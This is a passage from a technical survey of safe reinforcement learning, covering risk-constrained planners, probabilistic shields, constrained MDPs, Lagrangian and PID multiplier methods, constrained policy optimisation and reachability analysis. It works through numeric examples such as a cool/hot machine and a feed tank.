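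Even a perfect search over such policies could miss the best solution, which may need memory or random choices. Schmid and colleagues show that, for runs of fixed length without discounting, an optimal controller needs at most one random choice, a weighted coin toss before the run to choose between two deterministic policies. After that, it can choose each action using only the time, the current state and the bit that records whether the run has been safe so far.

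They also replace the stepwise search with one that provably finds the right weight. Their weight $\lambda$ is a reward for staying safe, and they prove that the safety and the cost of the best policy can only rise as $\lambda$ rises. They can therefore find the right value by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, then mix the policies found on either side of it so that the risk equals the threshold. For the plant with the idle, cautious and bold policies, this search would converge to a weight of 100 and return the fair coin toss between idle and bold, whereas Geibel and Wysotzki's search would stop at the idle policy and leave the whole risk allowance unused. However, Schmid and colleagues need a model of the process, and have to divide continuous states into a grid that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

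Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm, by contrast, can handle continuous states and an unknown process by using neural networks in place of tables, but learning may diverge and the final policy is not guaranteed to meet the limit. The estimate $\bar Q$ comes from the same learning process and may also be wrong, so the user needs separate test runs to measure the risk. Geibel and Wysotzki suspect that varying the weight from state to state would produce better policies.

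### Spending an allowance of risk

A controller can get the memory it needs by tracking how much risk it may still take. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the next action ends in failure half the time. If it doesn't fail, the risk $r$ from then on must satisfy $0.5+0.5\,r\le 0.6$, so $r$ can be at most 0.2. A controller that kept applying the original threshold of 0.6 could reach a total risk of 0.8.

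*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain RAlph, a planner for the problem that Geibel and Wysotzki posed. A planner uses a model to look ahead before every action instead of following a policy computed in advance. RAlph's search is based on that of AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and adds an estimate of risk.

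Before each action, RAlph simulates possible futures and stores them as a tree, with the present state at the root. Where the tree ends, a predictor trained on earlier runs supplies the expected payoff and the risk from that point on. RAlph then solves a linear program, that is, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all constraints are linear. Its unknowns are the probabilities $x_h$ of reaching each node $h$ of the tree. It maximises the expected payoff subject to

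$$\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{leaves}}x_h\,r_h\le\omega$$

where $r_h$ is the predicted risk at the leaf $h$. Further constraints make the probabilities consistent with the model. The solution tells the controller how likely it should be to take each action now. It draws one at random, observes the result, updates the remaining allowance and starts again from the new state.

In an example from Brázdil and colleagues, a gamble earns a reward of 1, then destroys the controller half the time and otherwise returns it to the same state, where the predicted risk is 0.4. The alternative earns nothing and has a predicted risk of 0.1. The gamble's total risk is $0.5+0.5\times0.4=0.7$, above the threshold of 0.6. The linear program still assigns it a probability of 5/6, because mixing it with the alternative brings the overall risk down to the threshold: $\tfrac56\times0.7+\tfrac16\times0.1=0.6$.

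Brázdil and colleagues compared RAlph with RAMCP, an earlier planner that also solves a linear program over a search tree but has no trained predictor and ignores risk while it builds the tree. In the Hallway tasks, a robot collects gold in a maze with traps that may destroy it. In the random walk, the controller chooses between a safer and a riskier bet and fails if it loses all its wealth. Each entry comes from 1,000 runs:

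| Task | Risk threshold | RAMCP payoff | RAMCP risk | RAlph payoff | RAlph risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hallway, 20 states | 0.10 | 30.8 | 0.082 | 46.8 | 0.094 |
| Hallway, 1,136 states | 0.10 | 93.2 | 0.649 | 281.7 | 0.001 |
| Hallway, 6.6 million states | 0.10 | timed out | – | 1,311.1 | 0.062 |
| Random walk, 50 states | 0.05 | 17.8 | 0.234 | 23.3 | 0.035 |

RAlph stayed within the threshold in every reported test. On the largest maze, it earned more with a threshold of 0.1 than with no limit (1,276), although removing a limit can never make the best policy worse. The limit helped the search by keeping RAlph out of large parts of the maze that were not worth exploring. On a small maze with a threshold of zero, RAlph learned to drive in circles until a random shift carried it past a trap that it could not safely approach.

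These results come without a guarantee. The predictor can be wrong, and if the linear program finds no solution within the threshold, RAlph raises the threshold to the lowest risk it estimates is achievable. RAlph also updates the allowance optimistically, as if the controller would have taken as little risk as possible after every outcome that did not occur. For example, suppose that two equally likely outcomes could both be made perfectly safe and that the threshold is 0.1. After either outcome, the update treats the other as using none of the allowance, so the controller may take a risk of 0.2. Because this applies to both outcomes, the total risk can reach 0.2, twice the limit.

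Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024), in *Threshold UCT*, found that RAMCP's allowance could grow in this way until the limit in effect no longer constrained the planner. Their planner stores a curve of achievable trade-offs between cost and payoff at each node of the tree. It uses these curves to divide the allowance among the possible outcomes in advance, so that the shares never average more than the total. They prove that, for any margin the user chooses, enough simulations per action will keep the planner's expected cost from exceeding the limit by more than that margin.

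*Avoid*, one of the tasks Kurečka and colleagues tested, closely matches the bounded-risk problem because stepping on a trap may destroy the robot, which incurs a cost of 1 and ends the run. Across the large mazes with thresholds above zero, including a variant in which traps do not end the run, RAMCP met the limit in at most half of the configurations and Threshold UCT in 80 to 100 per cent. They did not test RAlph, and they leave adding a trained predictor to future work.

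### Making the learner declare its risks

Dividing the allowance in advance also works for learning. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a "safety level" $q$ to the state, which is the largest risk still permitted from there. At the start, $q=\omega$. With every action, the learner must also assign a level $q'$ to each possible next state, under two rules:

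$$\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,u)\,q'(x')\le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(x')\ge\beta(x')$$

Here $\beta(x')$ is the program's precomputed upper estimate of the lowest risk achievable from $x'$, and it is 1 for an error state. In the example with the threshold of 0.6, the learner therefore has to assign 1 to the failure, which leaves at most 0.2 for survival.

Every policy that follows these rules has a risk of at most $\omega$, including the poor ones a learner tries early in training, so any standard algorithm can search among them for the highest return. The safety level also provides the memory that optimal policies need, and if $\beta$ is exact, the best policy under the rules is also optimal for the original problem. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on a streaming task, four grid worlds and a version of Pacman, with permitted risks between 0.001 and 0.05. The method stayed within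 the limit throughout training and achieved higher returns than two widely used CMDP methods. It usually learned a little more slowly than an unconstrained learner, and much more slowly when the safe route was hard to find.

The guarantee depends on knowing every transition probability that matters for safety. For Pacman, this meant modelling the ghost but not the coins, and the model still had more than 100,000 states. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities while the learner explores and recomputes the restrictions from the estimates. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate, and its theory covers only deterministic environments.

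Making the learner declare its risks in advance avoids a limitation of *shields*, which are safety filters computed from a model that block an ordinary policy's actions when they are too risky. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no such shield can both guarantee a limit on risk and leave every policy within that limit unchanged. In the paper's example, the process moves to one of two states with equal probability, each state offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the risk limit is 0.5. A policy that chooses the fatal action in only one of the states has a risk of 0.5 and is allowed, while a policy that chooses it in both is certain to fail and is forbidden. When the policy chooses the fatal action in the state it has reached, the shield cannot distinguish between these two policies, because it never observes what would have happened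 in the other state. It must either block an allowed policy or let a forbidden one through.

The declared safety levels provide the missing information. A learner that will take the fatal action in one state must give that state a level of 1 and the other a level of 0, so it can no longer take the fatal action in both. One common design for shields without such declarations compares each action with the safest alternative in the current state, but Heck and colleagues show that the risks it allows one at a time can together exceed the limit. They also construct shields that guarantee the limit is respected and become more permissive as they process more recorded histories, although they may need a great many.

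### Failing on purpose

A policy can meet the limit exactly and still use the permitted risk in a way no user intended. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that makes one decision, whether to attempt a task. Doing nothing has a cost of 0 and always fails. An attempt has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the user requires success in at least a quarter of runs, the policy with the lowest expected cost attempts the task in half of the runs and does nothing in the rest.

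The same behaviour appeared when they simulated a robot that had to cross an obstacle course with little effort and a success rate of at least 60 per cent. On the simplest course, the average effort was 16.4 in successful runs and only 1.0 in failed runs, because the robot mostly stayed near its starting point when it failed. Schmid and colleagues propose minimising effort in successful runs only, arguing that the battery power a crashed drone has saved doesn't matter. The average effort in failed runs on the same course then rose to 6.9, since the robot now failed while trying to cross. On a course scattered with round obstacles, the effort in successful runs fell from 9.2 to 7.0, because the robot used its permitted risk of failure to pass closer to the obstacles.

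Geibel and Wysotzki's formulation has this defect under some reward functions but not others. On their grid, an error forfeits the reward for reaching a goal, so the agent gains nothing by failing. In the feed tank task, every reward is zero or negative, and an error ends the run, which prevents further losses. If a correction would incur a large penalty, the controller may get a higher return by letting the tank overflow, as long as this happens rarely enough to stay within the risk limit.

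Adding a modest penalty for failure would not help. In the one-decision example, any penalty below 2 leaves the lowest-cost policy unchanged, because giving up still has a lower cost than trying, and the controller tries only because the limit forces it to. With a penalty above 2, the controller always tries, but the penalty then determines its behaviour and the limit has no effect.

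## Limiting the expected total of safety costs

Geibel and Wysotzki could write risk as an expected total cost only because each run ended at its first error and they did not discount late errors. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) does not generally require either condition. The designer can assign a safety cost to any step, let the run continue after a violation, discount later costs, and set separate limits for different kinds of cost, such as overheating and wear.

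The main attraction of this formulation is that safety costs add up over time just as rewards do, so a program can learn to predict both totals from the same experience, as Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm did with return and risk. As Wachi and colleagues point out, the two predictions also combine easily. If reward and cost have the same discount factor, then for any price $\lambda$

$$V^\pi_{r-\lambda c}=V^\pi_r-\lambda V^\pi_c$$

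A standard algorithm that receives $r_t-\lambda c_t$ as its reward therefore maximises the return minus $\lambda$ times the total safety cost, with no change to its code. Most of the methods below use this fact.

### Counting visits

No learning is necessary if the process has finitely many states and the designer knows all its transition probabilities. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, reduces this case to a linear program. The unknowns are not the action probabilities themselves but the *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy takes each action $u$ in each state $x$, with later visits discounted:

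$$m(x,u)=E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1(x_t=x,\;u_t=u)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The return depends on the action probabilities in a complicated way, because an action taken now changes which states come later. In terms of visits it is a simple sum, and so is the safety cost. The problem becomes

$$\max_{m\ge 0}\;\sum_{x,u}m(x,u)\,r(x,u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{x,u}m(x,u)\,c(x,u)\le d$$

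together with one equation for each state:

$$\sum_u m(x,u)=\nu(x)+\gamma\sum_{x',u'}P(x\mid x',u')\,m(x',u')$$

Here $\nu(x)$ is the probability of starting in $x$. The equation requires the visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals, so a solution cannot include visits to high-reward states that the process would never reach. The resulting policy takes action $u$ in state $x$ with probability $m(x,u)/\sum_{u'}m(x,u')$.

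For runs of fixed length, *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) counts the visits separately for each time step. It also explains why the usual planning method, which works backwards from the last step, no longer finds the best policy. That method chooses the best action in each state separately, but the limit on expected total cost applies to all the states together, and the best policy may have to choose actions at random.

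### Why one budget can call for one random choice

In one example, a machine is either cool or hot. When cool, it can run slowly for a reward of 1 and stay cool, or run fast for a reward of 3 and become hot. When hot, it can rest for no reward and cool down, or keep running for a reward of 1 and stay hot. Each step in the hot state has a safety cost of 1. The machine starts cool, the discount factor is 0.9 and the cost budget is 1.8.

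Always running slowly gives a return of 10 and no safety cost. Running fast when the machine is cool and resting when it is hot gives a return of 15.8 but a cost of 4.7, far over budget. Carrying on when hot instead of resting gives a return of 12 and a cost of 9. Among policies that always take the same action in the same state, only the slow one stays within the budget, and it uses none of it.

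Solving the linear program gives a better policy. It makes 6.2 discounted visits to "cool, slow", 2 to "cool, fast" and 1.8 to "hot, rest", with a safety cost of exactly 1.8 and a return of $6.2\times1+2\times3=12.2$. The policy runs fast in $2/8.2$ of its cool steps, or about 24 per cent, and always rests when hot.

It randomises in only one of the two states because a linear program that has an optimal solution has one with no more non-zero unknowns than constraints. Here there are three constraints, one equation for each state and one budget. Each state the machine visits needs at least one non-zero unknown, for the action taken there. The budget allows one more, so one state can have a second action. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) proves, for a much wider class of processes, that with $M$ constraints some optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a policy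 without random choices.

Linear programs of this kind are of limited use for large processes, even when the model is known. A state made up of ten measurements, each with ten levels, has ten billion possible values. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that general-purpose solvers scale poorly, and propose handling the dynamics and the constraints in alternating steps. When the model is unknown or the states are continuous, an agent has to learn a policy by trial and error.

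### Adjusting the price of safety cost

Lagrangian methods put a price $\lambda$ on safety cost and adjust it while the policy learns. They work with the *Lagrangian*

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V^\pi_r-\lambda\,(V^\pi_c-d)$$

For a given $\lambda$, the policy tries to make $L$ as large as possible, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r_t-\lambda c_t$. The program then compares the policy's safety cost with the budget and corrects the price:

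$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+K\,(V^\pi_c-d)\}$$

Here $K$ sets the size of the correction. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the policy's expected total safety cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, so we don't have to guess a penalty in advance. Geibel and Wysotzki's weight $\xi$ plays the same role as $1/\lambda$, but their search moves $\xi$ only in one direction and stops at the first violation.

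For the cool and hot machine with $K=0.2$ and a learner that finds the best policy for each price, the first six rounds go as follows:

| Round | Price $\lambda$ | Best policy when cool | Safety cost | New price |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | fast | 4.74 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.59 | fast | 4.74 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | fast | 4.74 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 1.76 | slow | 0 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.40 | slow | 0 | 1.04 |
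| 6 | 1.04 | fast | 4.74 | 1.63 |

The learner runs the machine fast when the penalty per unit of safety cost is below about 1.22, and slowly when it is above. The penalty keeps crossing this value, so the policy keeps switching. Over many rounds the machine runs fast 38 per cent of the time, which brings the average cost to the budget of 1.8, although no single round has a cost close to that.

Fully training a neural network for every penalty weight would take far too long, so programs alternate between small updates to the policy and small corrections to the weight. Proofs that this converges generally assume that the weight changes much more slowly than the policy. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) observes that when the weight changes slowly, the learner may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes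 full effect.

### Why the price overshoots

Delay also causes oscillation. The update adds up all past violations, so the penalty multiplier keeps rising while the safety cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling quickly. The multiplier peaks when the cost returns to the limit, which makes the policy needlessly cautious. It then falls until the policy exceeds the limit again. Stooke and colleagues identify this as *integral control*, the engineering term for correction based on accumulated error. They show that under gradual updates the learner behaves like a weight on a spring, swinging back and forth around the limit if there is too little friction.

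They borrow the remedy from the controllers that regulate temperature and flow in most factories. A *PID controller* adds up three terms, which respond to the accumulated error (integral), the present error (proportional) and the rate of change (derivative):

$$\lambda=\max\{0,\;K_P\,(V_c-d)+K_I\,I+K_D\,\max(0,\,V_c-V_c^{\text{previous}})\}$$

where $I$ is the running total of $V_c-d$, never allowed to fall below zero. Suppose the budget is 50 and the measured cost goes from 70 to 90, then back to 70 and down to 45. With $K_I=0.01$ and $K_P=0.02$, the price develops like this:

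| Round | Cost | Price, integral term only | Price, with proportional term |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 70 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

With the integral term alone, the Lagrange multiplier is still rising in round 3, after the cost has started to fall, and it hardly moves once the policy is back under the limit. The proportional term adds damping by making the multiplier peak together with the cost and drop sooner. The derivative term reacts before the cost reaches the limit. With $K_D=0.02$, the jump in cost from 70 to 90 adds 0.40 to the multiplier, and a jump from 20 to 40 would add the same amount even though the policy is within its limit. The derivative term ignores falls in cost, so it never discourages the learner from becoming safer. The integral term is still needed because without it the multiplier would drop to zero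 as soon as the cost met the limit.

Stooke and colleagues also tried the simpler fix of keeping the old rule and raising $K$. This reduced the oscillations, but $\lambda$ swung between extremes from one update to the next and returns fell. They also divide the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, so that a high $\lambda$ changes the direction of a policy update without making the update dangerously large.

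Suitable settings still depend on the scale of the rewards. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the right penalty weight for safety costs is also ten times higher, and the old settings take much longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the safety-cost part of each update to the same size as the reward part, which made learning nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

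Some overshoot happens because the learner gets better at its task. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned rewards for running in a wide circle, part of which lay outside the safe area. With a Lagrangian method, the robot stayed roughly within its safety-cost limit until it learned to run, when the cost rose faster than the method could raise the penalty. Starting with a very high penalty kept simpler simulated robots within the limit, but could greatly reduce their reward.

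### Small steps within the budget

As an alternative, Achiam and colleagues propose constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which recalculates the weight on the safety cost at every update instead of carrying it over. It looks for the small change to the current policy that would improve the return most while keeping the predicted safety cost within the limit. The effects of a small change are easier to predict because the new policy visits nearly the same states as the old one, so the program can estimate them from runs it has already collected.

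The estimate uses *advantages*. The advantage $A_r(x,u)$ is the extra return from taking action $u$ in state $x$ once, compared with following the current policy $\pi_k$, and $A_c(x,u)$ is the corresponding extra safety cost. CPO looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\;E[A_r(x,u)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi_k}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}E[A_c(x,u)]\le d,\qquad \bar D(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

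These averages use states from runs of the old policy and actions from the new one. $\bar D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new action probabilities differ from the old ones. The limit $\delta$ on $\bar D$ defines the *trust region*, within which the program relies on its predictions.

For a neural network, even this problem is too hard to solve exactly. CPO replaces the return and the safety cost with linear approximations around the current policy, and the divergence with a quadratic one. Suppose a robot's policy has only two adjustable numbers, one for speed and one for steering. Raising either by one unit adds 1 to the return, but raising speed also adds 4 to the safety cost. The current cost is 24, the budget is 25, and the trust region allows a total step of length 1. Without the budget, the best step would raise both numbers by 0.71 and bring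 the cost to almost 27. CPO raises speed by only 0.25, which uses up the remaining budget, and uses the rest of the step to raise steering by 0.97. The predicted return grows by 1.22, compared with 1.41 without the budget.

Because the approximations can be wrong, CPO then checks the proposed step against the original estimates and shortens it until those estimates meet the constraints. If no step in the trust region would bring the policy back within the safety limit, CPO ignores the reward for that update and reduces the safety cost as fast as it can.

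Achiam and colleagues also prove a limit on how far one update can exceed the budget:

$$V_c^{\pi_{k+1}}\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. This is often too weak to be useful. If an unsafe step costs 1, $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_c=0.1$, it allows an excess of 140, although the total discounted cost can never exceed 100. A stricter version of the update would keep every policy within the budget, given a safe starting policy and exact estimates, but Achiam and colleagues found that its steps would be too small for practical use. In practice, then, CPO relies on short steps and frequent correction rather than on its theorem.

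In most of their experiments, they also add a margin of safety by limiting a larger quantity than the true safety cost. At each step, they add the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. This gives the learner some warning before a violation, which a cost of 1 on entering an unsafe state does not.

### Projections, barriers and incentives

CPO has had many successors, and *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still builds on its predictions and trust region. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) first takes the best step for the reward and then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint. In the two-number example, the first step raises speed and steering by 0.71 each, and the second cuts the speed increase to 0.25. The return rises by 0.96, less than with CPO, because the second step shortens the update and the method doesn't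 use the spare length to increase steering further. But the same projection also brings back a policy that already violates the constraint, so no separate rescue rule is necessary.

Barrier methods change the objective instead of using a projection. One common choice adds a small multiple of $\log(d-V_c)$, which falls toward negative infinity as the cost approaches the budget. The push away from the budget is proportional to $1/(d-V_c)$, so it is ten times stronger with 1 unit of budget left than with 10. The logarithm is undefined once the policy is over budget, which is a problem when an untrained policy starts there or a noisy estimate puts it there. P3O instead uses a penalty that is zero within the budget and grows in proportion to any excess.

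Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that existing penalties start too late and so make learning unstable at the limit. This is fair to P3O but not to a logarithmic barrier, which acts well before the limit. Their own method, IP3O, rewards the learner for staying under budget and turns the reward smoothly into a penalty. With $z=V_c-d$ for the excess over the budget, the penalty is $\eta$ times

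$$f(z)=\begin{cases}z & \text{if } z\ge 0\\ \alpha\,(e^{z/\alpha}-1) & \text{if } z<0\end{cases}$$

For $\alpha=1$, a policy 1 unit under budget receives a bonus of $0.63\eta$, and no policy can receive more than $\eta$. If the bonus did not level off, the learner could gain more reward from extreme caution than from the task.

Hazra and colleagues state that IP3O finds a solution of the original problem if $\eta$ is at least as large as the optimal Lagrange multiplier. This seems too strong in general. When $\eta$ is larger than the multiplier, the bonus for reducing the cost a little further exceeds the reward lost by doing so, so the learner keeps the cost below the limit. For the cool and hot machine, whose optimal multiplier is 1.22, an $\eta$ of 2.44 with $\alpha=1$ leads to a cost of 1.1 instead of 1.8 and a return of about 11.4 instead of 12.2. Some users may want that margin. It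 is better to rely on Hazra and colleagues' second theorem, which bounds the error instead of ruling it out.

IP3O has an advantage over a fixed penalty weight here. The bonus shrinks as the policy becomes safer, so one mixture of fast and slow running is better than all the others, and the learner can settle on it. This works because IP3O applies the penalty to the estimated safety cost of the whole policy, not to the reward of each step.

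### Learning from old experience

CPO and similar methods need fresh runs of the current policy for each update. *Off-policy* methods store all past steps and reuse them, so they need less new data, which helps when runs are hard to collect. Most use a Lagrangian. They train one network to predict the return of an action and another to predict its safety cost, and adjust the policy to favour actions with a high predicted return minus $\lambda$ times the predicted cost.

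This makes the methods depend heavily on the two predictions. In *SGPC*, Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) suspect a vicious circle at the limit. As soon as the policy is within the limit, the multiplier falls and the policy goes back over it to earn more reward. The learner then spends little time on safe behaviour, so its predictions for that behaviour remain poor, and it may fail to discover which safe policies earn the most.

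The remedy gives the policy a safer example to imitate. For each stored state, the program generates small random variations on the action the policy would choose. It selects the variation that best balances a small change against a low predicted excess over the budget, and trains the policy towards it. The program omits this extra guidance if the original action is already within the budget or no variation is better. It uses the examples only in training and never substitutes them for the controller's actions, so the method is not a safety filter.

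The guidance tests the predicted cost from each state separately, whereas a CMDP budget limits the average cost. The guidance can therefore rule out a policy that meets the budget by offsetting high costs from some starting states with low costs from others. Liu and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same only if it already satisfies the added per-state constraint. The guidance also depends on a learned cost prediction, which they correct by its average error. This correction cannot remove errors that differ from state to state.

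### Zero duality gap and the last policy

Lagrangian methods raise a theoretical question. They solve a series of problems without a budget, and it isn't obvious that these can lead to the best value under one. For any price $\lambda\ge0$, the highest achievable Lagrangian

$$D(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$$

is at least as large as the best feasible return, because a feasible policy never pays more than it gets back from the term $\lambda d$. For the cool and hot machine, $D(0)=15.8$ and $D(2)=13.6$. The lowest value is $D(1.22)=12.2$, which is exactly the return of the best policy. The difference between the lowest $D$ and the best feasible return is the *duality gap*, and here it is zero. If the machine had to take the same action every time it was cool, the best feasible return would be 10 and the gap would be 2.2.

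Paternain, Chamon and colleagues prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the duality gap is zero when the policy may choose actions at random. The proof requires that rewards and safety costs be bounded and that some policy keep every safety cost strictly below its budget, which is called Slater's condition. A budget of zero violates Slater's condition because no policy can have a safety cost below zero. Altman had already found in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998) that the gap is zero for processes with countably many states.

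The proof again uses occupancy measures. For any two policies, there is a third whose occupancy measure is a weighted average of theirs, so its return and safety cost are the same weighted average of theirs. The best return at a budget halfway between two values is therefore at least the average of the best returns at those values. This makes the best return a concave function of the budget, which implies that the duality gap is zero.

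A neural network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting error is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how closely the network can imitate any given policy in the state where it does worst. They acknowledge that networks in common use often output only the mean and spread of an action, which is not enough to imitate every policy. The learner must also come close to the best policy for each penalty weight, which is not guaranteed in general. The result also assumes that the transition probabilities are fixed, if not known. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the policy must meet the safety limit for a range of transition probabilities and the duality gap is not zero.

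Even with a zero duality gap and the right multiplier, the last policy may exceed the budget. The theorem concerns only the best value. At a multiplier of 1.22, the machine's slow policy, its fast policy and every mixture of the two tie, just as the idle and bold policies did at a penalty of 100, so a learner that stops there could return any of them.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show the same effect with a patrol task in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a third. Choosing between the two permitted moves with equal probability solves the task. But for almost any pair of weights on the two requirements, the best policy either stays in one of the required regions permanently or neglects at least one of them. When they trained a policy gradually,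 it switched between such extremes only after a long delay. One weight passed the critical value after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy did not respond until about 390,000.

One solution is to keep the policies from all rounds and draw one at random before each run. This gives the right average cost but is impractical for large networks, because the program has to store every version. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a single policy that takes the current penalty weights (Lagrange multipliers) as an additional input, and continue to update the weights after training. If the agent has spent too little time in a region it is required to visit, the weight on that requirement rises and the policy heads there. They prove that the long-run averages then meet all requirements with probability 1. This guarantee suits a patrol that goes on indefinitely, but in one short run the machine may still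 follow the fast policy.

It may also be possible to make the last policy itself converge. If the program gradually changes the machine's mixture of fast and slow running, the ordinary update to the Lagrange multiplier makes the mixture circle around the right one. In an idealised version with very small steps, Stooke and colleagues' proportional term would damp this motion until the mixture settled at the right one. For processes with a known model, Grontas and colleagues design their alternating updates so that the final iterate converges without averaging over earlier ones.

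## Keeping every step inside the safe limits

A budget on expected cost lets careful runs make up for careless ones. That may suit wear on a pump, but it does not suit a feed tank, because keeping the level at 0.5 in one run does not undo an overflow in another. Averages can mislead even when nothing in the process is random. In *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), two CMDP methods learned to balance a simulated double pendulum and met their safety budget on average, but their policies were careful from some starting positions and incurred high safety costs from others. A state-wise constraint does not allow low costs in some runs to offset high costs in others.

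### Why checking the present level is too late

A tank's level can be within its limits when overflow is already certain, as it is at a level of 0.70 with an inflow of 1.8. At 0.74, an inflow of 1.25 is enough to make overflow certain, because the level rises by 0.02 even at full outflow. Checking only the current level would miss the danger, and even checking one step ahead would find it too late, because by then no outflow can keep the level below 0.75.

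If the surge lasts four steps, the level rises by at least 0.08 in total, so the highest safe level when it begins is 0.67. A tank above that level has to be drained before the surge. With an inflow of 0.8, the controller can lower the level by at most 0.025 per step, so a tank at 0.75 has to start draining four steps before the surge arrives.

The safe levels at each time form a *control-invariant set*, meaning that from every state in the set, some permitted action keeps the system in the set. If outcomes are random, that action must keep every possible next state in the set. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that no policy can guarantee avoiding failure from outside the largest such set. If a policy could, adding all the states it might visit would produce a larger control-invariant set, contradicting the assumption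 that the set was already the largest. In a deterministic process, this largest set is the viability kernel that Massiani and colleagues used to work out sufficient penalties.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes two uses for an invariant set. Once engineers have found the set, they can build it into the controller's own calculations or put it in a safety filter that works with any controller.

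### Tracking the worst future margin

*Reachability analysis* finds the largest control-invariant set by looking at margins. The margin $h(x)$ is the distance to the nearest limit, positive inside the limits and negative outside. For the tank it is the smaller of $0.75-y$ and $y-0.25$. The value $V(x)$ is the worst margin that the process will ever have if the controller does its best from now on. *CrossSafe* (2026), which concerns filters that work across different robots, gives the recursion

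$$V(x)=\min\Big\{h(x),\;\max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}$$

where $f(x,u)$ is the next state. An ordinary value function adds up rewards, whereas this one keeps only the worst moment. States with $V\ge 0$ make up the largest control-invariant set, and the action that maximises $V$ serves as a fallback.

If the tank is at 0.68 when the four-step surge begins, its margins at full outflow are 0.07, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and −0.01, so its value, the worst of these margins, is −0.01. From 0.62, the value is 0.05. A filter computes the value of the state that a proposed action would lead to, and uses the fallback instead if that value is negative.

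When the state has only a few variables, a program can solve the recursion on a grid. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables. Larger problems require learning, but the recursion is a poor basis for learning because it has many solutions. For instance, a value of −3 in every state also satisfies the recursion, as long as no margin is below −3. A learner that starts with estimates that are too low may therefore never correct them.

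The usual remedy, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *λ-Reachability*, mixes in the present margin:

$$V(x)=(1-\gamma)\,h(x)+\gamma\min\Big\{h(x),\;\max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}$$

This version has a single solution, but that solution can be wrong about which states are safe. At $\gamma=0.9$, the tank at 0.68 is certain to overflow, yet its value is about +0.008 because comfortable margins outweigh a small violation four steps away. At $\gamma=0.99$, the value is −0.008, which has the right sign. Programs therefore usually raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training.

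*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises earlier discounted versions for this change of meaning and proposes a recursion that keeps the original safe set. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead assigns value to the first safe arrival in a given base set. Discounting reduces the value of a late arrival but keeps it above zero, so a policy's value is positive wherever it has some chance of arriving safely.

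Chen and colleagues address a different weakness. In one-step learning, information about a distant failure moves back only one step per update. Their method instead learns from the worst margin over a random number of steps. On simulated and real humanoid robots, it located the boundary of the safe set more accurately than one-step learning. However, it evaluates a given policy, so a state it marks as unsafe might be safe under a better policy.

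### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A *control barrier function* also measures a margin, but the designer chooses the function instead of computing it from the recursion. In every state with $h(x)\ge0$, some permitted action must satisfy

$$h\big(f(x,u)\big)\ge(1-\kappa)\,h(x),\qquad 0<\kappa\le1$$

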